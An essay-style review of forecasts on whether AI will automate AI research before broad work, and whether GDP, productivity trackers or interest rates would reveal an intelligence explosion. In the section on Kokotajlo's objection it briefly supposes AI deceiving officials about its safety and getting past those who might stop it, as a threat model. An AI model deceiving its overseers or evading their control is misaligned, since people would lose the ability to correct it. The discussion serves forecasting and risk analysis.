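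AI could also ease the shortage by speeding up chip research. Erdil and Barnett respond that making more chips would require using AI throughout the semiconductor industry and its suppliers, which would itself be a form of broad automation. Their argument is persuasive for new factories but less so for better chip designs, which engineers produce on computers.

Their other evidence is that software libraries, laboratory equipment and coding assistants have automated parts of research for years without an intelligence explosion. The ten-task example in the previous section shows why this proves little, since earlier tools always left some tasks to people. Coding agents were also much weaker in March 2025 than they are now.

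### Is economic value the right measure?

Some critics object to comparing research and ordinary work by their effect on output. A cure for cancer would be worth far more to patients than it would add to GDP. A country that automated research on cyberattacks or weapons could gain power over its rivals long before its economy grew noticeably. Chan and colleagues raise the further concern that automated AI research could speed up AI capabilities more than work on safety.

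Barnett answered several of these critics. He said that he and Erdil were claiming that automating R&D alone would raise output by much less than automating labour broadly, not that technological progress matters less than other things. In his view, progress also depends on the infrastructure, tools and workers that turn a laboratory result into something people can use. When one reader asked whether he believed in superintelligence at all, Barnett replied that he expects AI eventually to match or surpass people in virtually every domain, but that he couldn't see how this undermined the argument.

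*Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) applies the same reasoning to health. No amount of medical research could have produced an MRI scanner in 1925, because the scanners depend on liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and affordable computers, which other industries developed later. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but engineers did not mass-produce it until the 1940s, when they borrowed methods from wartime factories that made explosives, aviation fuel and rubber.

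These examples show that a discovery can be almost useless without the industries to exploit it. Research still matters, since no factory could have made penicillin before someone discovered it. The comparison also fits AI algorithms poorly, because they can run in data centres that already exist. And the worry about power remains, because an AI system that can break into a rival's computers can cause harm without a bigger economy.

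### The case for research first

Paleka bases his forecast, written in 2025, on what AI companies choose to train their models to do. He thinks every serious company is trying to automate one job, AI research, because success there would make all other automation easier. In his view, companies can automate other work later, except where they need it to earn money or attract investors.

He predicts that automation will advance fairly steadily in AI research, where companies always push as hard as they can, and will come later and more abruptly elsewhere. For a year or two, the models available to a teacher or a novelist might be much worse at their work than they could be, simply because the best engineers were working on something else.

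Companies can use AI to speed up research long before they have a fully autonomous AI researcher. They can train it to turn rough instructions into code, launch experiments, notice strange data and flag training runs that go wrong. These chores take up much of a researcher's day, and a company can collect training data by recording its staff doing them. Paleka argues that tests of AI working alone would miss most of the resulting speed-up. He recommends measuring the whole company instead, because it decides where to use AI and benefits directly when its research gets faster.

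His exception for earning money is large, because AI companies need enormous revenue to buy chips and most of their potential customers don't do AI research. OpenAI built GDPval around 44 occupations, which suggests that it sees value in automating work other than AI research. Erdil and Barnett expect AI companies to make more money from systems that can handle ordinary office software than from systems that are brilliant at scientific reasoning.

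The industry's focus on coding fits both theories. Code is a large part of AI research, and customers everywhere will pay for it. Even Mechanize, a start-up run by Erdil, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu that aims to automate all work, has begun with software engineering. Barnett and colleagues justify this choice by the size of the software industry and its importance to everything else, without appealing to a feedback loop in AI research.

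### How far apart are the dates?

By 2026, several people close to the AI companies expected automated research very soon. In *Import AI 455* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes reaching the "reluctant view" that AI will soon carry out AI research from end to end, though probably not in 2026. According to The Decoder (May 2026), he gives a roughly 60% chance that AI will build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Redwood Research raised its estimate for full automation of AI research by the same date from about 15% to just under 30%. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two, the effective workforce of each leading company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems.

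If Clark is right about the date, automated AI research will very probably come first. Mass displacement by 2028 would require employers who have barely started using AI to replace much of their staff within about two years. But Clark's company would benefit from the success he predicts, and Redwood Research's lower figure shows how much informed people disagree.

Erdil's dates are much later. In April 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in Mechanize, that AI able to do everything a remote worker does might arrive around 2045. Besiroglu guessed it would arrive about five years sooner. He reasoned that AI had gained one major ability, such as fluent language or abstract reasoning, for roughly every thousandfold increase in training computation. Computation could grow perhaps another thousandfold or ten-thousandfold before data centres and chip factories took up a sizeable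 share of the world's output. That would add about one more major ability at the old rate, and Besiroglu thought AI still lacked several, including the ability to pursue a goal over a long period. The calculation depends on a fairly arbitrary count of abilities.

Besiroglu also told Patel that the term "intelligence explosion" is as misleading as "horsepower explosion" would be for the Industrial Revolution. Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance. He said he would change his mind if he saw evidence such as AI that could finish an unfamiliar, newly released video game with no guides to learn from, or OpenAI earning around $500 billion. Earnings of $100 billion would not surprise him much. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion.

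Someone can expect broad automation first without expecting it to take decades. Barnett's median date for US economic growth above 5% a year was between 2035 and 2040, about twenty years earlier than Erdil's.

### Which predictions have held up?

Neither mass automation nor automated AI research had happened by autumn 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses, and Anthropic said in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research.

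AI had nevertheless changed AI research more than most other work. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, makes this point in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He and his co-author Sayash Kapoor had been writing about how lawyers and journalists should adapt to AI, but found that software engineers and AI researchers had to adapt first. This counts somewhat against Erdil and Barnett's prediction, but that prediction was about AI taking over research *fully*, and people still choose the research questions.

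Their forecast for programmers has done better. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) predicted that AI would soon write the vast majority of code without immediately eliminating most programming jobs. They compared this shift to compilers, which already produce nearly all of the low-level code that computers run. Engineers would spend more time planning features, testing and coordinating with other teams. Software engineering could therefore be "one of the first, yet also one of the last" white-collar jobs to disappear. Willison (2026) describes a June 2026 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has not replaced software engineers, even though few professions are better suited to it.

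However, that success doesn't show that AI research will be automated last. An AI company could keep all its researchers while AI did nearly all the research, particularly if faster progress made each researcher more valuable. Jobs at AI companies could therefore last well into an intelligence explosion.

Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* agrees with Erdil and Barnett, but its reason is that AI seems to be improving at many tasks rather than becoming superhuman at a few. Later results support both descriptions. The higher automation rate on freelance projects is a broad improvement, but Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up of training code looks like superhuman performance on one narrow task.

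Paleka's prediction of steady progress in AI research is hard to check. The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads has jumped, which does not look steady, but the threshold in that measure may exaggerate the jump. His prediction of abrupt change elsewhere applies to the period after companies automate AI research, so nobody can test it yet.

Much of the evidence fits either order. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that some observers see the use of AI inside AI companies as the start of a feedback loop, while others see it as a new tool comparable to the spreadsheet. The table lists other findings that both sides can explain.

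| Finding by late 2026 | If broad automation comes first | If AI research comes first |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code at a leading AI company | Coding is the easy part of research, and people still do the rest | AI companies are automating their own work before anyone else's |
| Employers hire fewer young people for exposed jobs | The first wave of displacement has begun | Displacement is still small, although AI already leads much of the research at one company |
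| Agents complete more freelance projects, but still fail most of them | AI's abilities are spreading across the economy | Other work lags behind coding because companies trained for coding |
| AI has not doubled the speed of AI research | Research needs judgement and chips as well as code | The gains will come once AI can also choose the experiments |

If a leading company's AI did nearly all its research while most office workers still had their jobs and did them in much the same way, that would count against Erdil and Barnett's argument, which rules this out or at least makes it very unlikely. That outcome looked more plausible in late 2026 than when they wrote, because AI companies had automated their own work much faster than other employers had. The remaining obstacle to automating research is research judgement. If AI can learn it from the records and experiments that AI companies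 already have, AI research will probably be automated first. But if it takes the same broad competence that a good manager or lawyer needs, many office workers could lose their jobs before AI research is fully automated.

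## Would economic statistics reveal an intelligence explosion?

If AI companies automate their own research while most other work goes on as before, AI could improve enormously before the economy grows any faster. Yet many forecasters use economic growth to define the speed of *takeoff*, the transition from today's AI to systems far more capable than people. An intelligence explosion would probably show up late in official statistics, and even then they could understate its effects. Bond prices might move earlier, but they are hard to interpret.

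### Defining takeoff by growth

The best-known test comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before the start of the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks developers will build weaker versions of any very powerful AI first, and these will already have a large economic effect.

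Ajeya Cotra uses growth to define *transformative AI*. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she describes it as AI with as much impact as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and more specifically as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster. An economy that doubled every 25 years would then double every two and a half. Her definition assumes that people use the AI everywhere it would be profitable, so AI could meet the definition before growth had risen.

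Christiano's test depends on actual growth, and *A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains how sharply that growth could rise. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for people, and AI's output triples every year while people's grows by 3%.

| Year | People's output | AI's output | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 103 | 4 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 13 | 119 | 11% |
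| 3 | 109 | 38 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 225 | 53% |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 454 | 102% |

Total output more than doubles in the first four years and doubles again in the fifth, so this takeoff counts as slow. But AI's output grows at the same rate throughout and barely affects the total until about three years before it matches everything people produce. If AI's output grew tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced about an eighth as much as people. The economy would have grown by only about a quarter over the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast.

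### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that forecasters should care about the *point of no return* rather than growth. This is the point when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Some AI abilities would speed up growth after a delay, and others would cause a point of no return after a different delay. Without a reason to expect the two to coincide, growth is a poor guide to how much time is left before the point of no return.

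He describes several ways in which the point of no return could come first. An AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might pay for its advice. Governments could keep their best AI secret, or persuasion tools could damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on safety rules. An AI system with harmful goals might only need to help convince officials that the flawed method used to make it safe had worked, without seizing power itself. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a forum version of the essay, adds Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that regulation could keep AI out of most industries until it was powerful enough to get around the rules.

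Kokotajlo also argues from history that power can shift before growth accelerates. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans, yet world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. The industrial revolution is usually dated from 1760, and growth took off only around 1850. In Kokotajlo's view, people outside Europe had passed a point of no return long before that.

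A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* replied that European growth was already extraordinary by 1700. Britain's population had been growing by about 0.14% a year, enough to double it in 500 years. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, whereas standard estimates put the increase at around 50-fold. Kokotajlo agreed that growth in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world growth, and that his example was weaker evidence of a gap between power and growth than he had thought. Someone watching Europe's own economy might have had some warning.

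### Wouldn't powerful AI already be making money?

Critics have also argued that AI powerful enough to threaten human control would already be earning a lot of money. They reason that AI has far more ways to be useful than to take over, so some economic acceleration should come first. Kokotajlo answers that faster growth might require AI to automate about 30% of human tasks, and that those tasks could include the ones sufficient to cause a point of no return.

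The 30% is only a guess, but the weak-links model gives it some support. In the earlier ten-task economy, unlimited AI output on three tasks would raise total output by 43% if displaced workers stayed idle, and roughly double it if they all moved to the remaining tasks. Spread over ten years, these gains would add about four to seven points to annual growth. Economists would certainly notice, but growth would remain well below the 19% a year needed for a four-year doubling.

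According to Kokotajlo, Christiano replies that he expects companies to develop AI products much faster than earlier ones, so the AI products could speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better AI arrived. This is plausible for software that customers can start using overnight, but less so for factories and hospitals.

Kokotajlo accepts that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better measure than world output. Revenue has a similar advantage. OpenAI's reported recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion a year is less than 0.1% of world output, so it could grow very fast without visibly changing the total. When Kokotajlo wrote in 2020, people could cite the lack of major commercial uses as evidence that powerful AI was far away, but that argument is now much weaker. Like world output, though, revenue would not show an acceleration if a company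 kept its best models for its own research, or if the gains were in narrow capabilities that few customers would pay for.

### From the laboratory to the national accounts

National accounts usually value a company's in-house research at cost. If an AI company spends the same amount but makes ten times as much progress, its measured research investment hardly changes. Most of the benefit enters GDP only when customers buy the improved products or use them to produce more.

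In an earlier example, AI software improved a thousandfold in seven and a half months. If that began in January, it would finish in mid-August. The US government first estimates a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends, so by then it would have published figures only for the first two quarters. Even daily GDP figures might show very little, because most businesses would have had no time to use the new software. Payroll and adoption data can change sooner than GDP, but they too depend on what employers do.

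Kokotajlo imagines a case in which businesses take several years to deploy useful AI. By the time its effects reach GDP, research has already produced something far more powerful, and growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year without a period at 30%. In the reverse case, a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon gets past the people who might stop it but is too expensive to transform the economy, so growth rises gradually. Under Christiano's test, the first takeoff would be fast and the second slow, although people would have much more warning of the danger in the first.

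*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* makes the related point that industries where governments restrict AI, such as housing and medicine, can hold down GDP growth. Suppose protected industries account for half of spending and grow by 2% a year. If everything else grows by 20%, total growth is 11%. That rate falls if AI makes other goods so cheap that most spending goes to the protected industries. A reader who replied to the post suggested asking which measures would have shown computers replacing typists. The number of employed typists would have shown this, but GDP would not have.

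### How new goods can slow measured growth

Even perfect, instant statistics could show slow growth while people's lives improved enormously. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, explains why. Statisticians calculate real growth by averaging the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending:

growth = sum over goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity).

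If people spend 80% of their money on a good that grows by 5% and 20% on one that grows by 1%, total growth is 4.2%.

In Trammell's example, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. Concerts become common, but their quantity grows by only 1% a year. People have as much food as they would have had without the invention, plus music. But each extra meal adds less to their lives as food becomes plentiful, so they spend a growing share of their money on concerts, and measured growth falls towards 1%.

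In a simple case of Trammell's formula, a quantity c of either good gives a person c ÷ (1 + c) units of wellbeing. One unit of food gives 0.5 and ten units give 0.91, but no amount gives more than 1. If people divide their money to maximise their wellbeing, they spend on each good in proportion to c ÷ (1 + c)². With ten units of food and one of concerts, this is 0.083 for food and 0.25 for concerts, so food gets about a quarter of spending. Growth is therefore 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1%, or about 2%.

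| Years after concerts reach one unit | Growth, food only | Growth, food and concerts | Wellbeing, food only | Wellbeing, food and concerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.0% | 0.91 | 1.41 |
| 25 | 5% | 1.4% | 0.97 | 1.53 |
| 50 | 5% | 1.1% | 0.99 | 1.61 |

People with concerts start out better off than any amount of food could make people without them, yet their economy grows much more slowly.

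In this example, ideal statistics would still record roughly a tenfold rise in output if concerts spread quickly from nothing to one unit. But growth would then be slower, and after about 65 years measured output would be lower than if nobody had invented the string quartet. Real statistics often miss part of the initial gain, especially when a new product is free. Trammell stresses that growth would still be slower afterwards even if this separate problem were fixed.

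The same thing can happen repeatedly. Anyone can now download as many copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so people spend their money on new books instead. Trammell constructs an economy in which every good eventually becomes free and unlimited. As a good approaches that point, its quantity grows faster and faster, but people spend a shrinking share of their money on it. The two effects cancel exactly, so measured growth stays constant forever.

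Trammell thinks output could grow extremely fast if robots could make everything, including more robots. He notes that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and sees no reason why machines couldn't do better. But he gives a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human contact, will permanently keep growth from exceeding ten times its current rate, which is the threshold in Cotra's definition. Overall, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that growth will never exceed that threshold.

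The new-goods problem matters most for forecasts that cover decades. Trammell agrees that GDP is a good guide to prosperity in the short run, when the range of goods changes less. In the first year or two of an intelligence explosion, slow adoption would probably hide more of it from economic statistics than new goods would.

### Nordhaus's tests and Stanford's tracker

Economists can also look for changes in how an economy produces its output. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021, first circulated in 2015), Nordhaus asked whether computing and AI were about to push growth past a point after which it would keep accelerating.

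His model depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital, such as computers and software. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a version in which the number of workers is fixed, technology makes capital 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation stays constant, because capital can increasingly replace workers.

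The elasticity also determines how capital's share of income changes. If that share starts at 40% and effective capital rises tenfold, which takes about 24 years at 10% a year, the share rises to 51%. With an elasticity of 0.8, it would fall to 27%, because labour would be the scarce input. Capital's share can therefore help show whether machines are replacing people or complementing them, although it may change slowly.

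Nordhaus proposed six tests. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now monitors three of them, and the table gives its readings from around June 2026.

| Nordhaus's test | Sign of an approaching singularity | Stanford's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labour | Elasticity above 1 | Not tracked, because it is hard to estimate regularly |
| Productivity growth | Rises | Neutral |
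| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Strong evidence |
| Capital-to-output ratio | Rises, perhaps at an accelerating rate | Not tracked, because it could move either way |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises | One strong and two mild readings |
| Productivity growth missing from official accounts | Rises | Not yet tracked, because regular data are lacking |

In 2021 Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was "not near", which a forum summary, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, interprets as not before 2100. Productivity growth was slowing, when it should have been speeding up if a singularity were approaching. Overcoming Bias reports that four of Nordhaus's six tests pointed away from a singularity. These results were evidence that an economic singularity had not begun, but weaker evidence about the rest of the century, since a sudden improvement in AI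 could change the trends.

Stanford's researchers have good reason to leave out the capital-to-output ratio. Companies may build huge numbers of data centres before AI raises output much, which would push the ratio up. Later, more capable AI could produce far more with each unit of capital, which would push the ratio down. A forecaster who expected the ratio to keep rising might then mistake an acceleration for a slowdown.

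The tracker has 12 indicators, including some that Nordhaus didn't use. Two give strong evidence of takeoff, three give mild evidence and seven are neutral. Growth in electricity generation is slightly above its historical average, which counts as mild evidence. Growth in output, productivity and total energy use is still close to normal. The tracker also calculates the share of spending on an industry's products that goes to owners of capital throughout the supply chain. A share of 100% would mean machines were making the products without any human labour. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly.

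Stanford's researchers see "no decisive evidence of takeoff", and there seems to be reason for caution about even the positive readings because of the method behind them. The researchers estimate each indicator's trend up to 2019, then simulate what the indicator would have done if the trend had stopped in 2010. A value in the top fifth of the simulations counts as at least mild evidence, and one in the top twentieth as strong evidence. An indicator that has just kept rising since 2010 can therefore count in favour of takeoff. The two indicators with strong readings, capital's share of income and the share of business assets in software and research, were already rising before modern AI and have continued to rise.

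If all 12 trends had stopped in 2010, two or three indicators would still land in the top fifth by chance. Five is not many more than that, especially since several indicators measure similar things. The tracker could show a broad transformation of the economy, but none of its indicators measures whether AI research is accelerating.

### What interest rates could tell us

Bond prices depend on what investors expect, so they could in principle change years before growth does. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of transformative AI should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to kill everyone, or if they expect to be much richer, which also gives them more reason to borrow. Real interest rates must therefore rise before people will save and lend. *Pricing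 Transformative AI* (2025) likewise predicts that these beliefs will affect US Treasury bonds, even though they have no direct connection to AI.

In the simplest version of the standard model,

real interest rate = impatience + (a × expected growth) + yearly risk of extinction,

where a measures how strongly people prefer steady spending to sharp rises and falls. If impatience is 1%, a is 1 and growth is 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 20%, it would be 21%. With ordinary growth and a 5% yearly risk of extinction, it would be 8%.

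In January 2023, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Stanford's tracker uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds. By mid-2026 that yield was elevated but within its normal historical range, so the tracker counts it as neutral.

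Low rates suggest that investors don't confidently expect transformative AI soon, but investors could still give it a one-in-five chance. In the simple model, if investors are certain that growth will jump from 2% to 20% in 15 years, the 30-year rate is 12%. If they give the jump only a 20% chance, the rate is 3.7%, compared with 3% if they rule it out. The rate rises so little because a bond is worth most to its owner in a future without explosive growth, when money is scarcer, so that future largely determines the bond's price. A 20% chance of extinction within 30 years also gives a rate of 3.7%.

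Other objections concern how much people would save. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that "economic growth" is "not really one thing", and the kind of growth people expect could affect their saving. In Trammell's example, someone who expects only more food has little reason to save, but someone who expects wonderful new things to buy may want to save for them. The prediction about extinction is also doubtful, because people who fear that AI will kill everyone may keep saving in case they are wrong.

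A rise in interest rates would also be ambiguous. Rates could rise because governments borrowed more, or because companies wanted money for data centres that later proved a bad investment. Chow and colleagues expect both faster growth and the risk of extinction to raise rates, so we couldn't tell from high rates alone which of the two investors expected.

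## Which framing should guide forecasts of AI progress?

Forecasters can't study every link between better algorithms and lost jobs equally closely, and they disagree about where to start. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would start with how people adopt AI. Will MacAskill, Fin Moorhouse and the AI Futures Project start with AI's effect on AI research. RAND, a policy research organisation, would choose what to measure based on the decision at hand.

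### Start with diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and expects its effects to be profound but slow. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. On this view, employers, courts and governments have many chances to shape the outcome, and the speed of capability gains matters less.

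In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages and matches a kind of evidence to each.

| Stage | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

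Forecasters go wrong when they use evidence from the first stage to predict the last. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, while much of a lawyer's work depends on skills that are harder to test. Forecasts of lawyers' jobs should therefore be based on how well AI does ordinary legal work, in which clients leave out important facts and change their minds. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index do this in part. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into a warning system that would show when agents had become good enough to transform a particular field.

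Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. OpenAI can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

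The ChatGPT figure also shows that a change to one product can quickly remove an obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor say that use of thinking models rose dramatically after GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to use one. Other obstacles are much harder to remove. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious to everyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss AI that improves itself, because they think a better technical design can't overcome obstacles outside the AI system. This argument is persuasive for hospitals and air traffic control, but much less so for AI research, where adoption is quick. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 talk on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a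 discontinuity", so a forecaster who wants to know whether one is coming needs a different framework.

Some critics accept the economic forecast but think it answers the wrong question. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Its author cares more about whether AI will change what it means to be human to a greater extent than any earlier technology did.

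### Start with research feedback

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while total AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as total human cognitive labour.

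If human research effort grows by 4% a year and AI effort grows 500 times as fast, AI effort grows by 2,000% a year, or 21-fold. Suppose people start with 100 units of research effort and AI with 1. Total effort rises from 101 to 125 in the first year and to 549 in the second, by which point AI contributes 441. Someone tracking only total research effort would have had very little warning of the second-year jump.

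The comparison overstates AI's advantage because it counts better chips and algorithms as extra AI labour, but doesn't count human researchers' better computers and software as extra human labour. The growth rate of AI labour also matters less if research runs short of chips or experiments. But even if AI labour grew far more slowly than MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, it could still overtake human labour within a few years of becoming a good substitute for it.

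They put research first because they think institutions wouldn't speed up along with technology. If the past century's events had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. Ordinary procedures would cause trouble too. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. With technology moving ten times as fast, those 15 days would bring as much change as five months do now. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to prepare before the acceleration, for example by designing institutions that prevent a small group from seizing power.

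The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also expects AI research to determine the pace of progress. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk article written jointly with the "AI as Normal Technology" camp, the project's forecasters say they expect progress to accelerate rapidly around the time that AI automates AI research.

METR has a more modest reason for studying feedback. In their research note, Whitfill and Cunningham say that the risks METR assesses depend partly on how capable future AI systems will be. If feedback is about to speed up capability gains, a risk assessment based on the current trend will be out of date sooner than expected. They "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration", but they don't attach a probability to it, and the rough estimates for August 2026 suggest that feedback was still too weak. This is a good reason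 to keep measuring feedback, but a government can't use it to decide how worried to be.

### Let the decision determine the framing

Cunningham wants explicit economic forecasts as well as capability forecasts. He compares the present with early 2020, when a government deciding whether to lock down needed a clear idea of what would happen if it didn't. A predicted date for powerful AI is of limited use to a finance ministry that doesn't know what will happen to wages, land prices or tax revenue. Cunningham suggests paying a couple of dozen economics students to write very explicit five-page forecasts, with prizes for the most compelling.

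One of the few existing examples is a forecast from GATE. According to Cunningham, it has AI automating all work in 2034, by which point world output has grown tenfold. Wages rise dramatically at first and collapse only some time after full automation. A government that knew only the date of full automation might prepare for falling wages during years when they were rising.

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, drafted largely by language models under researchers' direction, recommends different evidence for different decisions. Workforce policy can respond to job losses and productivity changes as they appear, but safety and security measures should be based on what AI can do. The RAND report suggests two signs that should make planners reconsider any assumption that powerful AI is far off: AI that can complete, without help, software projects lasting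 several weeks, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research.

Fast research and slow adoption are compatible. The model by Cunningham and colleagues that separates narrow from broad capabilities can produce both from one set of assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against looking for a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* because a mixture could contradict itself, but this combination is consistent.

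Forecasters on both sides could also share some measurements. Cunningham's favourite is the rate at which the best available technology becomes more cost-efficient, in fields from transistors to data compression to corn growing. Researchers have tracked hundreds of these trends for decades. If AI became very useful for practical research, many of the trends should speed up before employment changed. They probably wouldn't show an acceleration confined to AI algorithms unless forecasters tracked those algorithms too.

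### Extrapolate trends or reason from task difficulty?

*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) compares two methods of forecasting AI progress. One extrapolates from what AI has done so far. The other estimates how hard a task is for any AI system, using facts such as how much computation the human brain performs and how much training data exists.

Extrapolation has produced some poor forecasts. In 2012 Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability over the previous twenty years, and concluded that it had a century or more to go. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It left out programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions, all of which seemed central by 2025, so a forecaster who extended every trend in the table would have missed them.

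Erdil thinks extrapolation works well for tasks that AI can already do at a basic level, but badly for tasks it can't do at all. For the tasks AI can't do, he uses the human brain as proof of what is possible. The brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 by the age of 30. AI companies already have enough computing power to match that total, and for most tasks they also have as much data as a person learns from. According to Erdil, they lack only a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

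Evolution found such an algorithm with at most 10^45 operations, a limit that Erdil takes from physics. He thinks AI developers have used between 10^26 and 10^30 so far, and expects their total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030. From 10^30, fifteen tenfold increases would reach the limit, and developers would make three of them by 2030. If the right algorithm is equally likely to turn up during any of the fifteen, the chance of finding it by 2030 is

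3 ÷ 15 = 20%.

Erdil halves this probability of human-level AI by 2030 to 10%, because his model might be wrong. But he thinks the true chance is significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The estimated chance by 2030 depends heavily on the upper limit. If 10^36 operations were certain to be enough, only six tenfold increases would remain, and the chance would be 50% before Erdil's discount. With his own limit, developers would need about 30 million times as much computation as they have used so far to reach a 50% chance, so the estimate is compatible with his much later date of around 2045 for AI that can do any remote job.

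A forecaster who reasons about difficulty still has to rely on trends. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast also started from the brain. According to a later assessment by Scott Alexander, quoted by a reader in a discussion of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Cotra predicted spending and chip prices quite well but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to less than a fourfold improvement, and 200% a year to a 243-fold one. She had based her assumption mainly on one study of image recognition, and had said it was the part of the forecast she was least sure of.

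The two methods suit different parts of both kinds of forecast. Time-horizon trends are a reasonable guide to coding, because AI already codes and METR can measure its progress (at least until the tasks become too easy). Research judgement and physical work have no comparable trend, so forecasters have to ask how much data exists and how easily AI can find out whether it succeeded. Erdil expects scientific reasoning to be fairly easy to automate, because evolution has had far less time to perfect it in people than vision or movement. But he also argues that scientists will keep their jobs for a long time, because those jobs involve much more than reasoning.

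### How good are the track records?

The most famous forecast of labour displacement is hard to score. In 2013, Frey and Osborne put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation, but they suggested only that this might take a decade or two. They were also estimating what computers could do, so the lack of mass unemployment doesn't prove them wrong. Their reasoning has held up less well, because, as Erdil points out, they expected computers to do best where a programmer could write rules for every situation, and language models then learned to write and code without those rules.

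Heads of AI companies have made bolder predictions with dates. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He seems to have been too early, since Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, and most companies surely rely on AI less. In May 2025 he told Axios that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20%. That period ends in 2030. Employment of the youngest workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen, as he expected, but only by about 11%.

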